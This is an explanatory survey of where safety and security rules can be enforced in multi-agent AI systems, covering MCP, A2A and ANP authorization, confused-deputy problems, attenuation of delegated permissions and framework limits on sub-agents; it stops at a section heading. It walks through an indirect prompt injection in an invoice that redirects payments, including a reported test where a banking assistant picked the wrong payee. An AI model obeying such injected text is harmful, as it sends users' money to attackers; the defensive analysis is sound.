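# Building safety and security into the protocol and framework layers of multi-agent AI systems

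## Agents, protocols, frameworks and the places where a rule can be enforced

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide a task among themselves. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it treats the task as finished. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call by name, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish agents, in which the language model determines what happens next, from automated workflows, which execute steps that a programmer fixed in advance.

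Once a model can act, its errors can affect more than the conversation. Wibowo and Polyzos give the example of a hallucination that causes a mistaken financial transaction or corrupts a database. Designers therefore want limits that hold even when the model is wrong or has been deceived. They can enforce these limits in five main places: the protocols agents use to communicate, the framework that runs the agents, the operating system underneath, the program that carries out the model's decisions, and the network interface that the agents' traffic passes through.

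### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its bills, and a finance employee asks the system to pay the supplier invoices that are due. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents. The company lets the orchestrator read invoices, look up suppliers, and pay up to €5,000 per invoice and €20,000 a day. These permissions are the orchestrator's grant.

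The orchestrator runs inside an agent framework, also called a harness. The framework assembles the model's input (the employee's sentence, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools) and passes it to the model as text. The model outputs more text, and if that text contains a tool call in the expected format, the framework extracts the call and runs the tool. The orchestrator can also have the framework start other agents, called sub-agents. Here it starts one to read the invoices and several to pay them. The permissions a sub-agent inherits depend on the framework.

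The agents need a protocol, a published set of rules for messages, to reach the invoice archive, the supplier records and the payment system. The most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools and data is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, and the servers offer the tools. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to that server. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, so the payment server may receive an amount and an account number without receiving the invoice. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent.

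In MCP, a "capability" is a feature that a client or server declares it supports. The older security literature uses the same word for an unforgeable token that proves its holder's right to use something. An MCP server's declaration that it supports tools does not determine who may use them, which MCP covers separately in its authorization rules.

A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), is for cases where the other party is itself an agent, possibly run by another company. A2A's documentation describes a user, a client agent that acts on the user's behalf, and a remote agent that accepts requests at a web address. If the company bought its supplier checks from an outside firm, the orchestrator would be the client agent and the firm's agent would be the remote agent. In a guide to version 1.0, the Agentic AI Foundation lists four objects that A2A standardises. An agent card identifies an agent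 and describes what it can do and how to reach and authenticate with it. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state. Messages carry the content, and an artifact is the task's output.

All of this runs as a handful of programs on a computer. The operating system decides which files they may open and which other programs they may start, and the payment order goes to the bank over the network. The model itself never moves money. It outputs text, which other software reads and acts on. Every proposal for enforcement outside the model depends on this separation between producing the text and acting on it.

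### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

One of the invoices contains a line of text asking for the supplier's bank details to be changed. A clerk would take this as a claim by whoever sent the invoice, and would probably telephone the supplier. The model receives the line in the same stream of text as the employee's request and may treat it as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the agent as a user, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in a document or web page that the agent reads, as with the invoice. The paper also points out that one agent's output becomes another's input. A summary by the reading sub-agent can therefore carry the request to a paying sub-agent that never saw the invoice.

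*GreyZone* (2026) reports a test of nearly this situation on a banking assistant made of several agents. The payment agent used an MCP tool to fetch a registered invoice containing a note meant to redirect the payment from the legitimate vendor to someone else. In one observed run, the assistant selected the wrong payee, filled in a payment method and then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. A single run gives no failure rate, but it shows a weakness in confirmation as a safeguard. The request that reached the user already contained the wrong name, so the protection depended on the user noticing it.

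The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The staff gave the compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

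Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse all file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to name files there. It cannot keep a list of sensitive files, because somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" but has no way to state which authority it is using for which act. The name "confused deputy" refers to this confusion about whom the compiler is acting for.

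A sub-agent that makes payments can end up in the same position, because its authority to pay comes from the company while the account number may come from whoever wrote the invoice. Hardy's remedy was the capability in the old sense, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Applied to invoices, this would mean that the sub-agent had no general right to pay into any account number it came across. It would instead hold a reference to the account in the supplier's record, which only the company's own systems could issue, so it could not use an account number from an invoice to make a payment. A language model makes the problem worse because it reads its instructions and its data as one text, whereas Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output. The model is therefore a poor place to keep the two authorities apart.

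### Accidents, attackers and the reference monitor

The company can also lose money by accident. For example, the reading sub-agent might misread €480.00 as €48,000. Safety concerns harm from any cause, including accidents, while security concerns harm that an adversary is trying to cause. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, drew a similar contrast. The designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents and errors but failed against a malicious user. The company's limit of €5,000 per invoice would stop the mistaken €48,000 payment, but it would only cap the loss to a fraudster, who can choose an amount below the limit.

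To defend against malicious users, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson then compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with these requirements. Most of it ran with memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to test completely.

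A language model does no better on those requirements. Text that it reads can change its behaviour, plenty of software acts without consulting it, and nobody can analyse it completely. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) therefore proposes two layers. A layer near the model explains refusals, refers ambiguous cases to a human and catches some abuse early, all on a best-effort basis. A separate mediation layer refuses any action outside the agreed limits, and only this layer carries formal guarantees. The paper develops the formal model but not the software, so the guarantees will hold only to the extent that a future implementation matches the formal model.

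*ActWithin* (2026) applies the same idea to payments and assumes that an attacker already controls the payment agent. The payer signs the permissible payments in advance. The agent can choose among them, reorder them, leave some out or submit them again, but it cannot forge a signature or alter the accounts. One trusted execution point authenticates each request, checks the shared records, and debits the money in a single indivisible step. It is an enforcement point in the full sense, a component outside the model that can allow or refuse an action. However, signature and quota checks do not show which revision of an order the business has settled on, so an out-of-date payment can pass every check.

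### The design principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collects eight design principles that security engineers still use. Levchenko, in *Principles* (2017), showed the original page to a university computer security class.

Several of the principles concern the checking mechanism. Economy of mechanism means keeping it small and simple, because errors that open unwanted paths do not show up in normal use. Open design means that protection must not depend on keeping the design secret. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and stored results must not outlast the permission they record. If a framework stores a supplier's approval at nine o'clock and the finance department withdraws it at ten, the framework has to drop the stored approval. Fail-safe defaults means refusing whatever no rule permits, which makes mistakes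 easier to notice. A supplier left off a list of permitted suppliers will complain when a payment fails, but if an account is left off a list of forbidden accounts, money can go to it and perhaps nobody notices.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The reading sub-agent doesn't need a payment tool, so it should not have one. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where feasible. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details might need both an agent's request and an employee's approval. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that several users share, such as a memory store that both the reading and paying sub-agents write to. Psychological acceptability means designing protection that people will use correctly. An employee who has to confirm two hundred payments a day, for example, will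 soon stop reading them.

Tallam (2026) applies these principles to agents in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, without claiming any new ones. Tallam argues that the setting has changed, since authority now passes along chains of delegates and the danger often lies in a combination of actions that the rules permit individually.

### Attenuation, checked on the invoices

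Least privilege needs a rule for the moment when one agent passes permissions to another. Write G(A) for the grant of agent A, meaning the set of all actions A may take at that moment, and G(A→B) for the grant that A passes to B. The rule of attenuation is then:

G(A→B) ⊆ G(A)

A can pass to B only actions that are already in A's own grant, so a grant can stay the same or narrow on its way down, but never widen. Tallam's stricter version requires each step to narrow the grant. For a chain from the employee through the orchestrator to a sub-agent, Tallam takes the intersection of all the permission sets along the way and removes expired permissions, so the last agent can do only what every party before it could have done. This held in every trial of Tallam's reference implementation, and a decision took a few microseconds. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees but does not formally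 prove them, and leaves testing the full system against live agents to later work.

The rule gives the right result in most of the invoice cases. The orchestrator may give the reading sub-agent permission only to read invoices. It may let a paying sub-agent pay up to €5,000 per invoice, or up to €3,000, but not up to €6,000. The injected text contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The orchestrator's grant doesn't include changing supplier records, so no sub-agent's grant can include it, and an enforcement point that applies the rule will refuse the change however persuasive the text is.

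The intersection rule limits the loss from some confused-deputy attacks without preventing them, although Tallam holds that it prevents such attacks by bounding what the deputy can do. Suppose the paying sub-agent leaves the supplier's record alone and pays €4,800 into the account given on the invoice. The sender of the invoice is not in the delegation chain, and the sub-agent is using a permission that everyone in the chain holds. The rule therefore blocks the payment only if the grant itself fixes the destination, for instance "up to €5,000, to the account in the supplier record". The protection from attenuation depends on how precisely a grant can describe an action.

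The other case is the daily limit. Suppose the orchestrator starts three paying sub-agents and gives each one its own limit of €20,000 a day. No sub-agent has a higher limit than the orchestrator, so each grant passes the test taken separately, and together the three can pay out €60,000. The subset rule compares permissions, while a daily limit is about a running total. Capping the total takes a second condition. If the sub-agents receive budgets b₁, b₂ and b₃, then

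b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ €20,000 − (what the orchestrator has already spent or set aside that day)

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes both conditions. An agent can delegate only a subset of its own capabilities. The system reserves each sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget, and when a sub-agent makes a payment, the system debits the parent's budget too. Some component has to track that budget at a point all the paying sub-agents must go through, and *ActWithin* gives this job to its execution point.

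### Five layers and what each can know

Where to put such a check depends on the information available at each layer. The table lists the five layers for the invoice example. In real products, a single piece of software may serve as two of these layers.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Messages between a client and a server or between two agents, with any credentials attached to them | A malformed message, or a request without valid authorization | Why the model made the request, and what happened over other connections |
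| Framework | The text each model reads, each tool call, and which agent started which | A tool call, the start of a sub-agent, or a grant wider than the parent's | Whether an invoice is honest, and what a tool does once it is running |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Opening a file, starting a program, or connecting to an address | Which supplier or invoice an action concerns |
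| Program | The exact values in each action, the company's records and the running totals | A payment over the limit, or to an account that differs from the record | Actions that take a route around it, and errors in the records themselves |
| Network interface | Traffic to and from agents, with its contents if the gateway can read them | A request to an unapproved destination, or a forbidden kind of request | Actions that stay on one machine, and the reason for a request |

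The rows for the operating system and the network interface are closely related. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents need network filtering at two levels. An operating system can restrict browsers, shell commands and other programs to approved domains or block their network access entirely. But it cannot tell a harmless recipient from a harmful one on the same messaging service, so agents also need an application-level filter that knows which accounts they may contact. When the paper appeared in May 2026, only some agents had even basic filtering, such as the list of web addresses that tools could access in an agent called IronClaw. Encryption also limits where a filter can work. *Alignment Contracts* places its mediator in a tool wrapper, in a proxy or at a point before encryption, because the mediator has to read the type of each request to judge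 it.

No row of the table contains all the information needed to make a decision about the suspect invoice. Tallam concludes that one component with access to the user, plan and session context should make each decision, rather than each layer deciding separately. The network, identity, endpoint and data controls would then carry out that decision.

### The main positions

Advocates of protection in the protocol argue that a rule in the message format reaches every product that uses the protocol. Deng and colleagues, for example, want messages between agents to mark which parts are instructions and which are content. Those who favour the framework argue that it is running when one agent starts another, so it can stop the sub-agent from starting with too much authority. Supporters of operating-system confinement want limits that hold even if everything inside the agent's process is hostile.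 Those who would put rules in the program argue that only code with access to suppliers, amounts and totals can tell a right payment from a wrong one. People who prefer the network interface value a single checkpoint that also covers agents the company did not write and cannot modify.

Defenders of thin protocols want the protocol to stay small and leave protection to deployers, who know their own risks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has largely taken this course. Its November 2025 specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and gives implementers a list of recommendations (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its tool rules likewise state that a human "should" be able to deny a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason.

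Almost no one in this dispute wants only one layer of defence. Deng and colleagues describe combining defences as normal practice, and *Alignment Contracts* keeps its best-effort layer even though it relies only on the other one. The disagreement is over which layer must still work when all the others have failed, and who has to build it.

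## The case for writing protection into the protocol

Supporters of writing protection into the protocol want the people who write the shared specification to be responsible for it. Many companies build MCP clients and servers, but few of them employ anyone who could design an authorization scheme. If the specification contains a rule and the SDKs (the code libraries developers use to implement a protocol) carry it out, developers ship the rule even if they have never thought about it. A rule in one framework reaches only that framework's users, whereas MCP's main SDKs are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

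Wibowo and Polyzos argue that designers should build safety into the architecture at the same time as capability. They treat every component of an agent as a dual-use interface, because a tool or memory store that extends what the agent can do also gives an attacker another way in. Their cautionary example is the original internet, which was developed without built-in security. They also name standardised protocols as one of four pillars for getting agents from different makers to work together.

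The case for protection in the protocol is stronger where agents from different organisations work together. If the outside firm that checks suppliers passes part of the work to a third company's agent, the framework of the company that pays the invoices cannot detect it. The third company's agent can learn whose authority it is acting on only if the messages carry that information in a format both ends have already agreed on. Zheng and Zhang (2026) found in *AgentRFC* that no current protocol stops an agent from passing on permissions that nobody granted to it.

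Supporters also argue that people leave out optional protection. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compared servers on the hosting platform Smithery with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of the others. Smithery puts a central authorization server in front of everything it hosts, so its customers get authentication whether or not they ask for it. The 35% is a rough figure because it represents only seven servers. The result is good evidence that defaults are effective, but this default came from the hosting platform's gateway rather than the protocol, which was available to both groups.

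### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications use a capitalized word to show how binding each rule is. MUST is an absolute requirement, and software that breaks it does not conform to the standard. SHOULD is the recommendation described earlier, and MAY means the feature is optional. A developer can skip most of the SHOULDs and all of the MAYs and still call the product conforming, so people who want protection in the protocol usually want it as a MUST.

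A MUST can also apply only when an optional feature is used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the specification of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. Implementations that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the document's procedure. Local servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow it; they take their credentials from their environment instead. The document's many MUSTs apply only after those choices, so an MCP server with no authorization at all breaks none of them.

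Zheng and Zhang extracted 37 binding or advisory clauses from eight MCP documents and sort their findings into four kinds. If software breaks a MUST, they count a failure to conform, and if it ignores a SHOULD, they count a missing safeguard. If the specification doesn't address a security question, they record a gap in the design, and if it barely specifies a whole area, such as the message format, they record a gap in the structure. A failure to conform is a bug to report to whoever maintains the software, while a gap in the design is better raised as a proposal to the specification's writers.

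In one of Zheng and Zhang's examples, MCP's rules for tools required servers to sanitize tool outputs (a MUST in the specification), but the reference SDK did no sanitizing. They list the November 2024 version of MCP as their source, so the SDK may have changed since. The rule was always going to be hard to enforce because tool output is often free text, and there is no reliable test for whether free text contains something a model will treat as an instruction.

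### How an MCP client obtains a token

MCP builds its authorization on OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, a string that it attaches to its requests. In the invoice example, the program is the orchestrator's MCP client, which needs access to the payment server. An authorization server interacts with the user and issues the tokens. It may belong to the payment server's operator or to someone else.

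The client first sends a request without a token. The payment server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document, which must list at least one authorization server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery*. The client then fetches the authorization server's own metadata and records the issuer identifier. It also checks that this metadata shows support for PKCE, in which the client creates a secret at the start of the exchange and presents it at the end, so that someone who intercepts the exchange halfway cannot complete it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the metadata does not show this support.

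The authorization server must identify the client program requesting access. In the method now preferred in MCP, the client's developer publishes a file describing the client at a web address, which serves as its identifier. The authorization server must check that the identifier in the file exactly matches that address and that the file lists the return address for the server's response. In the older method, dynamic registration, a client registers itself on the spot. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates this method but keeps it for compatibility. It will probably remain in use for some time, since *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found it common among the servers that use OAuth.

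Next the client opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. The client sends the payment server's address in a field called "resource" and requests permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. The employee approves, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.

Before the client uses an authorization code, it checks the issuer. A client that works with many MCP servers may also deal with many authorization servers, and a dishonest one could try to obtain a code that an honest one issued. The authorization response can therefore include the issuer's identifier, which the client compares character by character with the one it recorded earlier. If they differ, the client must not use the code. The check has a gap because including the identifier is only a SHOULD for authorization servers. If the identifier is missing, the client rejects the response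 when the server had announced that it includes one, and otherwise goes ahead. According to Model Context Protocol, a later version is expected to change this SHOULD to a MUST.

The maintainers considered giving every issuer its own return address instead of using the issuer check. Model Context Protocol's *Recommend issuer claim for auth* explains that they rejected this because the client's published file is static and cannot list every issuer in advance. The issuer check works with every registration method, which matters for a rule meant to apply to everyone.

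The client now exchanges the code and its PKCE secret for a token, naming the payment server again, and attaches the token to every later request. The payment server must verify that the authorization server issued the token for this server and refuse any other, so a token for the invoice archive does not work on the payment server. The payment server also must not forward the client's token to the bank. It has to obtain a separate one from the bank's authorization server. Many deployments need the rule against forwarding, since *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found that 81 of 119 servers relied on delegated authorization, in which the MCP server is itself an OAuth client of another service. However, binding a token to one server depends on the authorization server. Clients must always send the "resource" field, which names the server,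 but some authorization servers may not support it.

The credentials a client uses to identify itself to an authorization server are also valid only with that server. The client must store them under the issuer's identifier, must not use them with any other authorization server, and must register again if the MCP server switches to a different authorization server.

If a token is too narrow for a task, the payment server returns the scopes it requires, and the client requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. This keeps the client from losing earlier permissions in the middle of a job, but its grant tends to grow as the work goes on. The same document advises clients to request only the scopes they need. The two pieces of advice are in tension during a long task, and the document leaves the client to reconcile them.

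Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that all six authorization changes in this version of MCP use concepts OAuth practitioners had known for years. Supporters of protocol rules count this in MCP's favour, because familiar checks are easier to build and test than new ones.

### What a valid token leaves open

Before accepting a token, the payment server checks that it is genuine, is meant for this server, has not expired and carries the right scope. All of these checks still pass when a payment sub-agent has picked up the false bank details and orders a transfer of €4,800 to the fraudster's account.

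The token records that the employee let this client make payments, perhaps weeks ago, but not that she wants this payment. A scope typically describes a kind of operation (the specification's example is "files:write"), so checking it does not require reading the account number. The specification lets a server work out the required scopes from the details of a request, but somebody has to write that logic, and it would then be a rule in the program.

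Delegation is another gap. The token belongs to the client, so if the reading and paying sub-agents share a client, the payment server cannot tell them apart. The bank receives a different token, which the payment server obtained for itself. The bank can trace the payment back to the employee only if somebody adds that information.

The client can also pick the wrong server. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic link between a tool and its provider. If two connected servers both offer a payment tool under the same name, the client has to choose between them by its own rule. It may send a properly authorized request to a provider the company never meant to use. Binding each token to one server does not prevent this, because the client would hold a valid token for each.

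People who favour protection in the protocol can take most of this as an argument for extending the protocol, for example by adding fields for the chain of delegation and a signed link between tool and provider. The missing intent is harder to address, because the employee expressed their wishes in a sentence that a model interpreted, and no message format can guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

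### Identity between agents in A2A and ANP

In A2A, the agent card lists the authentication methods the remote agent accepts, called security schemes. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A's published guidance centres on HTTPS (the encrypted form of HTTP) and OAuth 2.0. A2A therefore relies on existing web security standards, as MCP does.

A card is a claim by whoever published it. A digital signature lets a reader check that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Zheng and Zhang describe card signing in A2A as optional, while some other analyses treat the cards as unsigned. The difference may be small in practice, because if a client also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can leave the signature off. Zheng and Zhang also found that A2A does not specify how far an agent may delegate, when a user must consent, what an agent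 must log or when credentials expire.

The lowest layer of the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) handles identity using decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a web standard. A DID points to a document that contains public keys, and an agent proves that the identifier belongs to it by signing with the matching private key. Two agents that have never met can therefore authenticate each other without a central registry and encrypt their messages end to end. A second layer lets them negotiate which protocol to use, and a third covers discovery, descriptions of what each agent can do, and the tasks themselves.

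A DID shows that the same party holds the key today as yesterday, but not that the party is honest or competent. Anbiaee and colleagues note that agents in ANP's open discovery declare their own capabilities, so a malicious agent can advertise skills it lacks to attract work. They also note that ANP does not require encryption of the context that agents share. Zou and colleagues find that ANP's white paper says less about access control and accountability than about identity and discovery.

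### Eleven properties a protocol should guarantee

If the problem is that some rules are optional and others are missing, designers need to know which rules a complete protocol would contain. Zheng and Zhang propose eleven properties for such a protocol.

| Property | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | Every agent presents an identity that others can check |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties a list of tools or skills to the agent that declares it |
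| Delegation monotonicity | An agent passes on only permissions that it has |
| Prompt integrity | Tool outputs and messages cannot change an agent's standing instructions |
| Consent explicitness | The user approves a sensitive operation before it happens |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | Errors and unclear cases lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
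| Credential and registry integrity | Credentials lapse when the session closes |
| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The protocol defines how sessions pause, resume and recover from errors |
| Composition safety | The other properties survive when a bridge connects two protocols |

The list overlaps with the principles Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Fail-secure defaults are their fail-safe defaults, and delegation monotonicity is the rule of attenuation. Prompt integrity is new, because programs in 1975 did not take instructions from the text of documents such as invoices.

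Zheng and Zhang write the properties as invariants, conditions that must be true in every state the system can reach. The one for delegation is the subset formula already given for attenuation, with A's original permissions as the limit. For audit, the number of records must be at least the number of messages:

audit_count ≥ msg_count

This formula is much weaker than the property it stands for. A log with one empty record per message would satisfy it, but nobody could use that log to find out who authorised a payment. The invariant for credentials requires revocation when a session closes, but MCP's July 2026 version has no protocol-level sessions, so for MCP the invariant would need to be restated in terms of token lifetime.

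To test the properties, Zheng and Zhang translate each specification into a formal model. The model distinguishes actions the protocol allows, events that happen on their own, such as a credential expiring, and actions by an attacker. A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small system with two or three agents and two capabilities can reach. Whenever it finds a state that breaks an invariant, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. It found 33 violations across the specifications of five protocols.

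That number needs some care. The silences count too, so part of the 33 measures the distance between the protocols and a standard that their designers never adopted. A person also has to interpret the prose of a specification before the checker can run, and Zheng and Zhang allow for violations that come from a mistaken model or an ambiguous text. A violation in a small model does hold for that model, whereas finding none would prove little about larger systems. (Their ANP is the "Agent Negotiation Protocol", so those results may not apply to the Agent Network Protocol described above.)

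They divide a protocol into six layers, from connection security to audit, and compare MCP, A2A, ANP and ACP, which is still in development. Only connection security is complete in all four, and every protocol has gaps in at least four layers. Encryption for the connection comes ready-made from the web. The gaps are in consent, delegation and audit, where agents differ most from ordinary web services.

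### Limits inside the credential

Zou and colleagues propose to close some of these gaps by writing an agent's limits into its signed credential. They argue that OAuth is designed for a person authorizing a program, whereas when two agents interact, neither is human and each needs to authenticate the other. Existing credentials also tie identity to a single thing, such as the client application or the holder of a key.

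InterSAGE would add a trust layer underneath MCP, A2A or ANP. Each agent would get an identity card, separate from A2A's agent card, with independent signatures for its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting it runs in. Someone who broke into the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the original. Each skill or tool the agent advertises would become a signed credential tied to the agent's DID, and whoever wants to use the agent could check these credentials before work begins.

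The limits narrow in four stages, from the developer to the operator, then to an endorsing body and finally to the running system. In the invoice example, the developer might sign that the agent may make payments at all, and the company, as operator, might restrict this to €5,000 per invoice. The credential for today's job might allow payment to one supplier only. A recipient verifies the signatures, then separately applies its own policy. Zou and colleagues see the main benefit as limiting the effect of mistakes. If a system works out permissions only at run time, a badly configured policy can widen them without anyone noticing. In the InterSAGE chain, a policy error at a later stage cannot grant more than the previous stage signed for.

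The agent keeps an audit trail by adding each action to a chain of records, where a later change would be detectable, and signing it with a key that the operating system's kernel protects. The group's earlier design, BlockA2A, used a blockchain for both the audit trail and access control, which added fees and delays and required all participants to share a ledger.

InterSAGE is a position paper, and Zou and colleagues leave proofs, performance measurements and experience from real use to later publications. Prompt injection does not change an agent's developer, code package or operator, so a deceived agent still has a valid card. The signed ceiling limits what that agent can do, as attenuation does, but only as precisely as the signers described the permitted actions. The scheme also depends on recipients checking the credential.

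### Whether good designs have produced secure software

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A, CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) on 14 kinds of vulnerability, which cover authentication, authorization, integrity, confidentiality and availability. CORAL routes agents' messages through a central server and uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and blockchain wallets for identity and payments. ACP is a lightweight web protocol with optional message signatures, and its working group has announced a merger with A2A.

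Louck and colleagues used very different evidence for each of the three protocols. They ran 50 trials against CORAL's official server. For ACP, they built a simulation that only partly checked signatures, to imitate a lax deployment. They judged A2A from the literature alone, including an earlier paper of their own. Their overall scores rank A2A as the most exposed and CORAL as the least, but this ranking should not carry much weight because it compares a literature review with a live test.

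The CORAL results are the most useful part of the study because they concern real software. The server rejected every forged or replayed message, and in no trial did personal data from one session reach another. But in all 50 trials it accepted a connection from a client that presented a wrong key, and in all 50 it accepted an agent that did not belong to the session. It also did not limit how fast a client could open new sessions. The server blocked forged messages by tying each message to an open connection, so this protection relies on connections that the server did not properly check. Louck and colleagues leave to future work whether an attacker could exploit that combination. They attribute the flaws to the server software and say that the CORAL standard does not necessarily share them.

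In the ACP simulation, altered and replayed messages got through, and made-up passport numbers leaked. The experimenters had weakened the signature checks, so the simulation doesn't measure how often real deployments fail. But it shows what can happen when a system relies on signatures and skips part of the check, as an optional rule allows.

Anbiaee and colleagues studied designs only. They identified twelve risks, four for each stage in the life of a system: setting it up, running it and updating it. The risks for the update stage, for instance, include old credentials that remain valid after an update and a return to a version with known flaws. For each protocol they rated likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 1 to 3 and multiplied them:

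R = L × I

A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The ratings come from specifications and expert judgement rather than incidents, because there were few public deployments.

| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Exposed, because enrolment is open or weakly authenticated | In between | Exposed, for the same reason as MCP | Low to medium, because of DIDs |
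| Running | High | Moderate | High | Mixed |
| Updating | High | Partly limited by OAuth | High | Lower than the others |

Anbiaee and colleagues rated the risks of several protocols, including Agora, in which agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents. No protocol was rated low on every risk, even at the setup stage, where ANP does best. The likelihood ratings depend partly on whether a protective control is mandatory, optional or absent, so the method assumes what supporters of protocol rules want to show, that mandatory controls make systems safer. Some of the ratings also need checking against the current specifications. For example, the paper says that MCP tokens rarely expire, but the July 2026 MCP specification recommends, but does not require, short-lived tokens.

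Together, the two studies show that a sound identity scheme in a protocol's design does not guarantee secure code. ANP gets its better ratings mainly because it uses DIDs. CORAL uses DIDs too, but its official server let in clients with the wrong key because the code that accepted connections never checked it. This result comes from one server, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, and nobody has tested ANP's implementations in this way.

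The further work is mostly testing, and some rules are much easier to test than others. A tester can send a server a token meant for a different server and see whether it refuses the token. The same kind of test could have caught CORAL's missing key check. Zheng and Zhang built their tool partly for such testing. It replays the violations it finds in a specification as tests against the SDKs, 42 of them so far, although Zheng and Zhang are withholding the details until the maintainers have had time to respond. For rules that can be tested this way, a MUST in the specification and a public test could well achieve what supporters hope for. A requirement to sanitize text has no comparable test, and making it a MUST did not get it into MCP's reference SDK.

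## The case for limits in the framework when one agent starts another

When a framework creates a sub-agent, it supplies the sub-agent's instructions, tools and credentials. Protocol rules take effect only later, when an agent sends a message. People who want limits in the framework therefore argue for setting those limits when the sub-agent is created.

The main argument for putting limits in the framework is that it has information the other layers lack. When the orchestrator in the invoice example needs a sub-agent, its model outputs a request and the framework acts on it. At that moment the framework has the parent's identity, the parent's grant and a description of the task. The payment server has only a token, which may be the same for every sub-agent. The operating system may detect only one program, since several sub-agents can run inside one process. Neither has enough information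 to apply a rule like "the sub-agent that reads invoices cannot pay them". The framework can apply it by not giving that sub-agent the payment tool.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) points out that in an ordinary company network, an administrator sets up an account for each person or service before it starts work, whereas agents create and stop other agents while they work, often with little human oversight. Asking the user to approve every step would leave security decisions to people who may know nothing about security. A rule in the framework applies every time, even without human oversight.

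### What a sub-agent can inherit

**Context and memory.** The easiest way to brief a sub-agent is to copy the parent's conversation. A sub-agent that makes a payment needs only the supplier, amount and due date, but a full copy also gives it every invoice the orchestrator has discussed, the finance employee's earlier messages and any injected text among them.

**Tools.** If the framework simply passes on the parent's tools, the reading sub-agent can make payments and perhaps run commands on the computer.

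Credentials are a separate matter from tools because a password or token may work outside the tool it came with. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, adds the parent's login profiles to the sub-agent's own as a fallback, so a sub-agent with no login for a service can use its parent's.

A budget can limit money, model calls or time. If every sub-agent gets a copy of the parent's limit, the total allowed grows with each sub-agent. For example, if the parent can pay out €20,000, three sub-agents could each pay out €20,000 too. If sub-agents have no limits of their own, one stuck in a loop can use up the whole budget.

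**Lifetime.** A sub-agent that the orchestrator started to handle one invoice may keep running all day. It keeps its permissions and the information it gathered that morning, even if that information is now out of date.

A sub-agent that makes payments doesn't need the right to start or stop other agents. If it can start agents, one mistaken instruction can become many. If it can stop other agents, an attacker who takes it over can shut down the sub-agent that checks its payments.

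### How one compromised agent affects the others

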